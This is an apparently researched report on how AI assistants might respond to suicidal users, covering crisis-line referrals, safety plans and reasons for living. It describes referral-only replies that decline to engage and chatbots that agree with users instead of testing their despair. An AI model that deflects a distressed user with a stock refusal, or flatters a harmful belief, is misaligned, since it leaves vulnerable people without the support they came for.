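# Should AI systems strengthen a suicidal user's protective factors or only refer them to humans?

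## The choice an assistant faces when a user is suicidal

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework, computer code and job applications, and some also tell them that they are thinking of suicide. An assistant can give the number of a crisis line, a phone or text service for people in acute distress, and say little more. It can also stay in the conversation and help the person think about what keeps them alive, such as close relationships, plans for the future or ways of getting through a bad night. Clinicians, researchers and AI companies disagree about how much of this a chatbot should do.

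*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites World Health Organization figures showing that suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29. About 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some of them will try talking to a chatbot before anyone else, and at certain hours it will be the only listener available to them.

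### Suicidal thoughts and the limits of prediction

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. Clinicians call ideation passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when the person thinks of ending their life. Planning, intent, preparation and an attempt go beyond active ideation. Self-injury without a wish to die is a separate behaviour, although many people experience both.

People do not move through this order one step at a time. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a person can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. Someone may wish to be dead at nine in the evening and be making weekend plans by ten, or the reverse. Warning signs can also build up over several days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something quite different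 after earlier signs of distress.

Nobody can say with certainty which of these people will attempt suicide. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. He compared suicide to a slot-machine jackpot, which needs several symbols to line up at once. A clinician who read "high risk" as a forecast of death would be wrong about 96 times in a hundred, and some of those patients might be harmed by psychiatric care they no longer needed. A "low risk" rating is also misleading, because a person who has kept their suicidal thoughts private may act on them soon afterwards. Saltz and Leibowicz report that mental health professionals still disagree about how far it is right to assign risk levels at all.

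Software that scans millions of conversations faces a further difficulty because few of them involve a suicidal user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, then among a million people it will find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it will also flag about 10,000 who are well. Only about one flagged person in a hundred will have the disease. OpenAI could set its detection system to flag fewer people, but the system would then miss more of those in danger. Predicting what a user will do next month is harder still than detecting what the user is expressing now.

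An assistant also usually has less information about the user than a clinician does. Past suicide attempts and past self-injury are the strongest predictors of a later death by suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history. An assistant therefore cannot identify which users will attempt suicide and help only them. Its responses have to suit the large majority who will not die by suicide as well as the few who might.

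### Risk factors and protective factors

A risk factor is something associated with a higher chance of suicidal behaviour, such as a past attempt or isolation, whether or not it is a cause. A protective factor makes an attempt less likely even when risk is present. *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide*, a public guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sorts both into four groups. The table gives examples from each.

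| Level | Risk factors | Protective factors |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A previous attempt, depression, chronic pain, money or job problems, hopelessness | Coping and problem-solving skills, reasons for living, a strong cultural identity |
| Relationship | Bullying, the loss of a relationship, social isolation | Support from partners, friends and family; a feeling of connection to others |
| Community | Poor access to healthcare, discrimination, local violence | Ties to school and other institutions; consistent, good healthcare |
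| Societal | Stigma around seeking help, unsafe media portrayals, easy access to lethal means | Reduced access to lethal means; cultural, religious or moral objections to suicide |

Reasons for living are whatever a person names as grounds for staying alive. The CDC's examples are family, friends and pets.

Some entries in the two columns are near opposites, such as isolation and connection, but others have no counterpart. Being free of depression does not give someone a reason for living, and a person with depression, a recent bereavement and a past attempt may still have a daughter whose graduation they mean to attend. This is why Saltz and Leibowicz treat protective factors as independent of risk factors. The distinction matters in practice because a helper cannot undo a past attempt or change someone's childhood, but can ask tonight about the daughter or the friend who usually picks up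 the phone. Conversation can influence the factors in the individual and relationship rows of the table far more easily than those in the other two.

For its list of protective factors, the CDC cites one review of self-harm in adolescents and young adults and another of suicide in older adults, which leaves out most of middle age. Well-connected people attempt suicide less often, but this does not show that helping someone feel connected for an hour will prevent an attempt. Only studies of the help itself can show whether it does, including studies of safety plans, the short written plans that crisis workers draw up with a person.

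### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

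These figures are rough, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The count of users could be too high because it includes false alarms, or too low because it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent and leaves out people who wish to be dead but only hint at it.

ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users by July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week. In its May 2026 account of its safety work, OpenAI called such cases uncommon but gave no new percentage, so the current share is uncertain.

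Many more people use chatbots for less serious problems, though estimates of how many vary widely. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of US adults who use chatbots for mental health support at 13 to 17 million. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a Stanford policy brief by William Agnew and three co-authors, cites a survey in which 24% of 2,000 US adults said they had done so, which would mean more than 60 million people. The two figures presumably differ because they define use differently.

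### One disclosure and three replies

Suppose a user has spent half an hour getting help with a job application and then writes, "I don't think anyone would miss me."

The sentence does not mention death. It may express loneliness at the end of a bad day, a passive wish to be dead, or more advanced suicidal thinking. Psychologists who hold the interpersonal theory of suicide would listen for thwarted belongingness, the sense of being cut off from other people, and perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off if one were gone. On their theory, the two together can produce a desire for suicide. OpenAI's count of users with explicit signs of planning or intent would probably not include this person.

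A referral-only response gives crisis contacts and otherwise declines to discuss the matter. It might read: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I'm not able to help with this, but trained people are available right now. In the US you can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, at any hour." The user gets a way to reach a person within seconds, and the company can settle the wording in advance with clinicians. But the assistant has not found out whether the user is thinking of suicide. A user who was just lonely may wonder what they said wrong. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a teenager who talks about their distress for the first time, takes the stock referral as a brush-off, and is less willing to try again with anyone.

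In active engagement, the assistant stays in the conversation and works on the person's safety and protective factors. It might say, "That sounds like a lonely thing to carry. When you think that nobody would miss you, do you also have thoughts of ending your life? You can tell me either way. If you are having those thoughts, or if tonight gets harder, you can call or text 988 at any hour. I'd also like to hear what's been going on. Has anyone or anything made this week a little easier?"

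The assistant asks plainly about suicide because the right next step depends on the answer. Its closing question lets the user mention a relationship or a reason for living without insisting that they must have one. The assistant also avoids the easy mistakes of agreeing that nobody would care or claiming that plenty of people would, which it has no way of knowing. Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians as acknowledging the pain and then working with the patient to gently test the thought against the evidence. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users can acknowledge the pain but fail to test the thought.

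An assistant can also discuss the user's relationships with the aim of connecting them to someone outside the chat: "I'm glad you told me. That sounds lonely. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? I'm an AI, and someone who can be with you or hear your voice can do more tonight than I can. Who would be the least difficult person to contact? It could be a friend, a relative, or a counsellor on 988. If you like, we can write the first line of the message together and keep talking while you wait for an answer." This approach requires more of the user, who may have nobody to name or may have good reasons for not wanting to call anyone.

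If the user answered yes to the question about suicide, an assistant using either of the longer replies would have to become more direct and find out how immediate the danger was. Kaveladze and colleagues say it should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back.

### Where the disagreement lies

All three replies include the crisis line. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject thinks an assistant should provide it, and Saltz and Leibowicz found that most of the large AI companies agreed on this in early 2026. The dispute is over what else the assistant should do.

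Agnew's group argues in the Stanford brief that chatbots do not respond reliably to people in crisis, and that companies should make sure chatbots transfer these users to appropriate resources and never pass for therapists. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act like gatekeepers, the teachers, clergy and other non-clinicians who learn to notice suicide risk, ask about it and connect the person to help. They would also let a chatbot keep supporting the user through conversation when the user sees that as the best help available. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that an assistant may do harm simply by cutting off a person in crisis, and that chatbots could guide people towards their protective factors without offering therapy.

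Agnew's group ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from them. Because the logs come from people who came forward after being harmed, they can show how conversations go wrong but not how often. Kaveladze and colleagues argue for design principles but do not test a chatbot built on them. They disclose that several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and that two work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide-prevention skills. One of their proposals, legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines, would benefit companies like Microsoft.

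Clinicians don't always agree here either. When OpenAI had experts judge whether ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable or undesirable, the experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people answering by coin toss.

Much of the argument depends on whether the user would call a crisis line if given the number. For someone who would, a short referral may be enough, and a long conversation with a chatbot could delay the call. A short referral does very little for someone who would not call.

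## What a referral to a crisis line achieves

To get help from a crisis line, a person has to notice the number on the screen, decide to call or text, wait for an answer and then talk to a stranger, sometimes about something they have told nobody else. People drop out at every step and, as far as anyone has counted, most do so before they call or text.

### From the number on the screen to the call

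The nearest thing to a count of how many referrals lead to calls comes from a search ad. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues ran an ad for the US national crisis line for 16 days in 2019 (*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, 2023). Google showed it when someone searched for one of 28 suicide-related terms or something close in meaning. The ad appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks, and the page it linked to led to 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 times the ad appeared.

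The 0.6% is based on how many times the ad was shown, so someone who searched five times that night could count five times, and the share of people who called was probably higher. Google may also have put its own crisis banner above the ad, and some searchers may have called from that. But a few of the 101 callers would presumably have found the number without the ad.

A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, let the researchers compare different kinds of search. People looking for help clicked on the ad 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people whose search terms openly expressed suicidal thoughts or intent. After clicking, the two groups used the page about equally, although this finding rests on just 118 clicks. Besides a phone number, the page had stories from people who had been suicidal themselves, calming activities, and descriptions of what happens when you contact each service.

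Search companies have added helpline notices to suicide-related results since 2010. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied ten months of searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places at the time and Bing in only two, so the researchers could compare searches with and without notices. They found no significant difference in what people searched for later. Of those who clicked on a notice, 38.6% made further suicide-related searches, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click.

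But search logs do not record phone calls, and anyone can dial the number on a notice without clicking on it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as evidence that search-based referrals are largely ineffective at getting people to use helplines, though search logs cannot establish that. Onie and colleagues mention US reports that banners raised calls to the hotline by 10% in some cases.

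Social media platforms often show a hotline automatically when a user searches for or posts about suicide. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that few studies had examined whether young people then use it. Ajmani and colleagues cite the 2023 trial to support the claim that few people use a hotline when it appears without context. A chatbot's referral might do better because it can respond to what the person has just written, but it might do no better if the wording is the same every time.

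Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that a cold referral, in which the helper gives a number or link and leaves the person to act on it, could be counterproductive. They cite *Impact of Online Mental Health Screening Tools on Help-Seeking, Care Receipt* (Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020), which followed 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to online mental health questionnaires. Those who used a questionnaire that referred them to in-person care later searched for ways to end their lives at a rate about 73% higher than the others.

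That result is worrying, but it has little to do with crisis lines because the referrals were to in-person treatment. The outcome was also a search, not a suicide attempt. The researchers didn't decide who used which questionnaire, so people in worse trouble may have ended up on the sites that recommend in-person treatment. They asked for large randomised trials. Cheng and Yom-Tov studied crisis notices and found no sign of harm.

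### Why people do not call

Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear what the counsellor might do. Counsellors who judge that someone is in imminent danger may send emergency services with or without the person's consent, a practice known as active rescue. In the United States, this can mean police at the door and an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people with experience of suicidal crisis will not call a helpline for this reason, and that active rescue is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that young people avoid in-person services partly for a similar reason, the fear that caregivers will automatically become involved.

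The case for active rescue is clear when someone has already begun an attempt. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers, two of whom said an attempt was in progress when they rang. How people fare after a rescue they did not want is much less clear. The study could not measure this because counsellors did not invite callers to take part if their calls required emergency services. The most favourable figures on US crisis calls therefore leave out the people whose experience a frightened user would most want to know about.

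Gould and colleagues summarise an earlier study of callers whom counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk. The more a caller engaged with the counsellor, the more likely they were to reduce the danger together, without emergency services. This suggests that a caller who says very little for fear of the police may make it harder for the counsellor to avoid sending them. An assistant that recommends a crisis line could explain this, though it cannot promise that nobody will come.

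Other people don't know that lines exist, feel ashamed, or doubt that a call would help. Some worry about burdening the person who answers, an especially painful obstacle for someone who already believes that others would be better off without them. Kaveladze and colleagues also list bad past experiences as a barrier, and a person who has called before and felt dismissed learns nothing new from seeing the number again. According to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, suicidal users have found formal online help too impersonal and too focused on information, and it sometimes left them feeling hopeless.

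Some people also have no suitable line to call. Most suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, but most of the research comes from rich ones. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone lines. Most were from North America and the United Kingdom, with one from Taiwan and one from Lebanon, where the helpline was open for 18.5 hours a day. All nine reported less suicidal distress after the call, but a referral can't offer that benefit to a user whose country has no line.

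Ajmani and colleagues point out that suicide-related acts can have legal consequences in many countries. People there may have good reason to be careful about whom they tell. An assistant that gives everyone the US number, or gives a local number without its opening hours, may send someone to a line that nobody answers.

### Getting through to a counsellor

In the United States, most people who call the national crisis line get an answer. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, reports that the line answered about 83% of calls in July 2022, when it adopted the number 988, and about 90% in September 2025. The average wait stayed between 31 and 39 seconds over that period. The line received about 460,000 calls in September 2025, so roughly 46,000 ended before a counsellor picked up. Some of those callers changed their minds, and technical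 faults cut off others.

Text and chat have been less dependable. Monthly answer rates ranged from about 82% to nearly 100% for texts and from about 70% to 99% for chats. The average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. This matters for AI assistants because someone who has chosen to type about suicide may not want to say it aloud. Text conversations also take longer, averaging 53 minutes of a counsellor's time compared with 14 for a call. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* describes a 2025 survey in which about three in four call centres reported staff shortages.

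Some groups are served less well than these averages suggest. The Spanish-language service answered about 84% of its calls and 76% of its chats in September 2025. A dedicated service for LGBTQ+ young people handled nearly 70,000 contacts in June 2025 and closed the following month when its federal money ran out. Congress has since restored the funding, but in March 2026 officials were still working out how to meet the requirements.

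The answer rates also exclude anyone who gives up while listening to the menu, because GAO counts a contact only after the person has chosen a service. People who open a web chat must first fill in a short survey. The extra questions in an earlier version evidently turned people away, because when 988 shortened the survey, so many more people stayed connected that waiting times rose for a while at the LGBTQ+ service.

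Crisis lines would struggle if AI companies suddenly got many more users to contact them. The 988 line received about 673,000 calls, texts and chats in September 2025, while OpenAI's estimate the following month implied that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users were at risk each week. Those users live all over the world and many would never call, so the figures are not directly comparable. But when advertising and technical improvements brought a surge of texts and chats in the summer of 2024, answer rates fell and waits grew.

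### What people say after talking to someone

Gould and colleagues interviewed their 437 callers an average of 13 days after the call. They had called 12 US crisis centres between April 2020 and August 2021, before the line became 988. Many had been in serious danger. Just over half had attempted suicide at some point in their lives, and about four in ten said they had wanted to die more than to live when they called.

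Nearly 98% of respondents said the call had helped, including 72% who said it had helped a lot. When asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 70% answered "a lot" and 18% answered "a little". Ten people in the whole sample said the call had made no difference or had made things a little worse.

Studies of related services, which Gould and colleagues summarise, point the same way but are less glowing for chat and text.

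| Service | How many said it helped | Effect on suicidal feelings or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeline calls (Gould and colleagues, 2025) | 98% | 88% said the call stopped them from killing themselves |
| Follow-up calls from Lifeline centres (2018) | 91% said the calls kept them safe | 80% said the calls stopped them from killing themselves |
| Veterans Crisis Line (2021) | 82% | 83% of suicidal callers said the contact helped stop them |
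| Lifeline web chat (2021) | 67% | Nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
| Crisis Text Line (2022) | Nearly 90% of all texters | Nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal by the end |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the services. Interviewers phoned the Lifeline callers days later, whereas the chat and text services used automatic surveys, and people may be kinder to a human interviewer. The Crisis Text Line figure for helpfulness also includes texters who were not suicidal. Among Crisis Text Line users, those with severe depression, anxiety or isolation were less likely to feel better afterwards and more likely to feel worse.

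The callers who gave interviews were probably not typical either. Counsellors asked 1,169 people for permission to pass on their details, and 269 said no. Of those the researchers then tried to interview, 141 never answered and 42 declined. Callers who had died or were in hospital could not have been interviewed. Missing these callers might make the results look too favourable. In a study of young callers in China, those whom researchers could not reach again were more likely to have started their original call with high suicidal intent.

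### How much of the improvement comes from the call

None of the five studies in the table had a control group of similar people who did not get through. People tend to ring when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few hours later whatever they did. Comparing distress before and after the call counts all of that recovery as the counsellor's effect. Asking callers whether the call stopped them is better, but they have to guess what they would have done otherwise.

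These studies can show that callers valued the conversation and that few felt harmed by it, but not how many lives the line saved. A randomised trial could measure that, but it would mean deliberately leaving some suicidal people's calls unanswered, which ethics boards are unlikely to allow.

Some studies use even less informative measures. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes an analysis of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% had a "favorable outcome". A call counted as favourable if the counsellor resolved the problem or referred the caller to a local provider, so a referral would have counted even if the caller never followed it up. The review rates the study at high risk of bias.

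Researchers writing in *JAMA* in April 2026 used death records instead. They projected the trend in US suicide deaths since 1999 as if 988 had not launched, then compared the projection with actual deaths from July 2022 to December 2024 (AJMC, 2026). *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri) reports that nearly 4,400 fewer teenagers and young adults died by suicide than projected. That is a fall of 11%, and the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* adds that it was sharpest in states with more answered 988 calls.

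This is the best evidence so far that a crisis line prevents deaths, and the pattern across states makes coincidence less likely. But a state that funds 988 may also fund mobile crisis teams and clinics, and the projection depends partly on how one treats the pandemic years. ScienceAlert's *The 988 Hotline Is Saving Thousands of Lives, US Study Suggests* reports that the researchers saw no similar change in England, which it describes as having no comparable lifeline at the time. But England had the Samaritans, a long-established helpline, and the United States had a national line before 2022, with a longer number. The researchers therefore tested the effect of making an existing service bigger and easier to remember, not the effect of having a crisis line rather than none.

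### The weeks after the call

Callers can still be in danger after a good call. About 41% of the callers in Gould and colleagues' study had thought about killing themselves again by the time of the interview. The figure was 52% among those who had been extremely likely to act when they called. In an earlier study of the same line, callers' hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling in the weeks after the call, but their intent to die did not fall further.

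*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, the Chinese study mentioned above, followed callers for up to a year. Of the 1,656 callers the researchers reached at least once, 278 (about 17%) went on to a further suicidal act. The study included only high-risk callers, so this rate is a poor guide to callers in general, but it suggests that one conversation is rarely enough for people in that much danger.

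Some centres therefore ring people back. The US government began funding follow-up calls in 2008, and callers with a past attempt or a high risk score were the most likely to say that these calls had stopped them from killing themselves. There was no control group here either, and people who disliked the follow-up may have stopped answering.

Crisis counsellors also make referrals. About half of Gould and colleagues' callers remembered receiving one for mental health services, and it made no significant difference to whether they found the call helpful, felt it had stopped them, or had suicidal thoughts again. All three outcomes were better when callers felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked through problems with them and attended to their safety. Callers reported both the counsellor's behaviour and the outcomes, so a good mood may have influenced both answers. Even so,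 the study gives little reason to think that passing on contact details is what makes a crisis conversation helpful.

### Cold referral and warm handoff

In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next one, for instance by making the call with them and staying until someone answers. This could help the many people who respond to an offer of help but don't call. In Onie and colleagues' US campaign, about 85% of clicks on the ad did not lead to a call, although the page it opened had little except the crisis line's number.

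Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but they don't say how large the difference was. In an electronic referral, one provider normally sends a request to another, so the receiving clinic has the patient's name and can get in touch. A chatbot that displays a phone number does less, so the advantage of a warm handoff over a displayed number would probably be larger than its advantage over an electronic referral.

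This may not hold in a suicidal crisis. An adolescent with depression may have days or weeks to take up a referral, while someone in crisis may need an answer within minutes. A handoff to a text line with a 12-minute wait could feel like a second rejection. The handoff also works best when the person trusts the helper who makes it and wants to go. Someone who avoids crisis lines for fear of the police may be more alarmed by an assistant that offers to connect them than by one that just gives the number, especially if connecting them would mean passing on their name or what they have said.

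Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff. It could at least remove some of the steps at which people give up by finding a line that is open in the user's country, offering text as well as voice, and staying in the conversation until a counsellor replies. Many people who see a number never use it, so these measures would probably help more of them reach a counsellor, though nobody yet knows how many more.

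## How crisis workers strengthen protective factors

Crisis workers strengthen protective factors mostly by finding something the person already has, such as a cousin who is easy company or a habit that has got them through bad nights before, and making it easier to use the next time they are in danger. A worker with half an hour cannot give someone a new friend or a purpose in life. The best-studied method for making existing supports easier to use is the safety plan.

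### The safety plan, step by step

In *Safety Planning Intervention*, Stanley and Brown (2012) describe a plan they designed for emergency departments and other services that see people in crisis. Staff there usually assessed a suicidal patient's risk and, if the patient did not need a hospital bed, sent them home with a referral. But between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or dropped out very quickly. Suicidal crises can be short, so helping someone through the worst of one may lower the risk.

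The clinician first asks the patient to describe the recent crisis, what set it off and how they reacted. The two then write the plan together in the patient's own words, which takes 20 to 45 minutes. Stanley and Brown give the example of a 28-year-old father who had lost his grandfather and then his job, and attempted suicide after an argument with his girlfriend. The table shows the steps in his plan and which protective factor each one targets.

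| Step | What his plan contains | Protective factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | Feeling worthless and hopeless, urges to drink, intense arguments with his girlfriend | None directly, but they tell him when to use the other steps |
| 2. Things he can do alone | Playing the guitar, watching sport, working out | Coping skills |
| 3. People and places that take his mind off things | An Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, a cousin, the local coffee shop | Connection to others |
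| 4. People he can ask for help | His mother, his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor | Support from family and friends |
| 5. Professionals and services | His psychiatrist, the local emergency department, the national crisis line | Access to care |
| 6. Safer surroundings | Changes to what he keeps at home | Reduced access to lethal means |

The patient starts with what he can do alone. Stanley and Brown argue that getting through an urge without help, even briefly, makes people feel less at the mercy of their suicidal thoughts. In the third step he looks for company, but he doesn't have to tell anyone that he is suicidal until the fourth. The friend who is best at distracting him may be the wrong person to tell, so the clinician asks whether he would really contact each person on the list and whether that person would help or make the crisis worse. Patients can leave out a step if they dislike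 it or can't name anyone for it. A patient in immediate danger should skip all the steps and go to an emergency department.

The clinician leaves the discussion of how to make the patient's surroundings safer until last, because patients may be more willing to have it once they see they have other ways to cope. A relative or friend often helps with this step. Before the patient leaves, the clinician asks how likely they are to use the plan, what might stop them and where they will keep it. *Safety Planning*, an article about discharge from psychiatric hospitals, cites the argument that a written copy saves people from having to solve problems when they cannot think clearly.

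The crisis line is one entry in the fifth step, so an assistant that gives only the number offers a small part of what a clinician would write down with the same person.

The six steps leave out reasons for living, though some other versions of the plan include them. As a result, the father's plan does not mention his two young children, even though he went to hospital because he thought of them and told the doctor that he could never do this to them.

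### How well safety plans work

The best-known test took place in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. In 2018, Stanley, Brown and their colleagues compared veterans who had made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls with veterans who had received usual care. Over the next six months, those with plans and calls showed 45% less suicidal behaviour, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, and the veterans' system began extending the programme to all 140 of its health care systems. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that the programme also doubled the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment. The study was not randomised, although that article says it was, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

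Brown University (2017) describes a similar study of nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals. Those who received specialised screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls had a 20% lower risk of attempting suicide and made 30% fewer attempts in total. The researchers did not assign patients at random either.

A 2021 meta-analysis combined the two studies with four others, for a total of 3,536 adults. Suicidal behaviour was 43% less common among people who had made a safety plan, or one fewer person with suicidal behaviour for every 16 who made a plan. Safety plans had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. In the letter *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, House (2022), an emeritus professor of psychiatry, called the reviewers "too sanguine". Some of the studies had not defined suicidal behaviour clearly, and only one had explained how it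 counted self-harm when the person's intent was uncertain, which leaves room for bias in deciding which incidents count. House thought the field needed better studies before anyone could conclude much, even though common sense made safety plans tempting to support.

*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, stronger study. The researchers randomly assigned 800 people awaiting trial in two US jails to two groups. All of them had attempted suicide in the previous month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. One group made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who could call them up to eight times after release. Both groups had a year of monitoring, with emergency referral if they needed it. Among the 655 people who were back in the community and could take part, the group with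 plans had 55% fewer suicide attempts and 42% fewer suicide events, a measure that covers attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicide-related hospital stays.

The plans did not reduce the share of people who had at least one suicide event during the year, which was about 55% among those with a plan and 53% among the others. The benefit came among people who had many events. Twelve people with a plan had ten or more, compared with 27 people without one. The overall result held when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Three people in the study died by suicide, too few to show whether plans prevent deaths.

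Weinstock and colleagues also examined why the plans worked. They had expected the plans to increase people's sense of belonging, improve their ability to cope with suicidal urges and bring more of them into treatment. Belonging explained about 5% of the effect on suicide events, coping about 9% and treatment visits none. So a safety plan may prevent attempts without making people feel measurably more connected. This fits Stanley and Brown's account, in which the coping activities are mainly meant to distract, and any pleasure or meaning is a bonus. An hour with a cousin, for example, may help by distracting someone while the risk is high, whether or not it strengthens the relationship.

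The evidence for adolescents is much weaker. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five US studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. Their estimate for attempts was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. Some comparison groups had also done a little safety planning, which would hide part of any benefit. Albaum and colleagues suggest that the plan may suit adolescents less well because their attempts are more often triggered by conflict with other people, which the plan may not address. This gap in the evidence matters for AI companies because Saltz and Leibowicz cite data suggesting that up to one in eight US adolescents use chatbots for this kind of support.

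### Follow-up calls and caring messages

Most of these studies tested the plan and the calls together. During a call, the clinician might review the plan, ask about suicidal thoughts and help the person find treatment. Staff in the veterans' programme keep calling until the person is in care. The calls might have prevented attempts even without a written plan.

Researchers have also tested contact without a safety plan. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials with adults who had attempted suicide. Eleven relied on phone calls, letters, postcards or cards, and seven of those found no benefit. One of the other four used coping cards, which are a kind of safety plan. In another, a single call one month after discharge reduced further attempts, but a call at three months did not.

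Caring messages, the lightest form of contact, are short letters, postcards, emails or texts that express concern and ask for nothing in return. According to *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt*, messages in programmes for young people offer encouragement and coping tips, and sometimes remind the person of the reasons for living they gave earlier. The clinician who discharged the person usually sends them. Homan and colleagues report that early research on follow-up letters found a significant reduction in suicide deaths, but a later trial of crisis postcards found no benefit.

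A World Health Organization programme gives people a one-hour session after a suicide attempt and then nine follow-up contacts. *Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (2017) pooled three trials of the programme, with 2,028 people, and found 80% lower odds of dying by suicide. No other intervention in the review significantly reduced deaths. But Homan and colleagues rate the main trial, which ran in several low- and middle-income countries, at high risk of bias.

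Across 23 trials of all kinds of brief help, Homan and colleagues found that the odds of another attempt fell by 28%. When they adjusted for unfavourable trials that may have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant. They consider that adjustment unreliable because the trials differed so much.

Few studies test the safety plan separately from the follow-up calls. In one study of 142 adolescents, which was not fully randomised, everyone made a plan and then received either one or six calls. Albaum and colleagues say the extra calls may have led to better outcomes. A randomised trial across eight emergency departments paired the plan with more screening instead of calls. Suicides and suicide-related visits fell by 43%, though the screening may explain part of the drop. In the jail study, researchers contacted the comparison group during the year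 too, so the result probably reflects more than the comfort of hearing from someone. The people with plans took only two or three calls each on average.

The evidence is stronger for combining a plan with follow-up contact from a person than for using either alone, and *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion. This weakens the case for adopting the plan without the human follow-up.

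### Reasons for living

Psychologists have measured reasons for living since 1983, when Marsha Linehan and her colleagues published the Reasons for Living Inventory. Respondents rate how important each of a list of possible reasons for not killing themselves would be. The reasons include confidence that they can cope, responsibility to family, concern for their children, fear of suicide, fear of disapproval and moral objections. Later research has generally found that people with higher scores report fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts.

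In *Reasons to Live*, Singer (2024) looked at the reasons people give without a list to choose from. A Reddit user had asked people who used to be suicidal what had kept them alive a little longer, and more than 15,000 replied within a day. With the help of software, two experts sorted the answers into four themes: selflessness, hope about the future, sensory pleasures and fear of ending up worse off. The sensory pleasures show that a reason for living can be small. Someone who has no answer to "What do you live for?" may still be able to name something they would miss. But only survivors could reply, and people who died may have had the same reasons.

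As with social connection, the link between reasons for living and fewer suicide attempts does not show that raising the subject helps. Despair makes it hard to see reasons that were obvious a month ago, so a low score may be a symptom of the crisis rather than its cause. People with many reasons for living are also likely to be better off in other ways. *Meaning of life as a resource for coping with psychological crisis* set out to compare patients in crisis with and without suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The hypothesis was that those without would have more reasons for living, but also more hardiness, happiness and vitality. If that is right, any of these differences could account for some of the protection. Asking about reasons for living could also hurt a person who can't find any.

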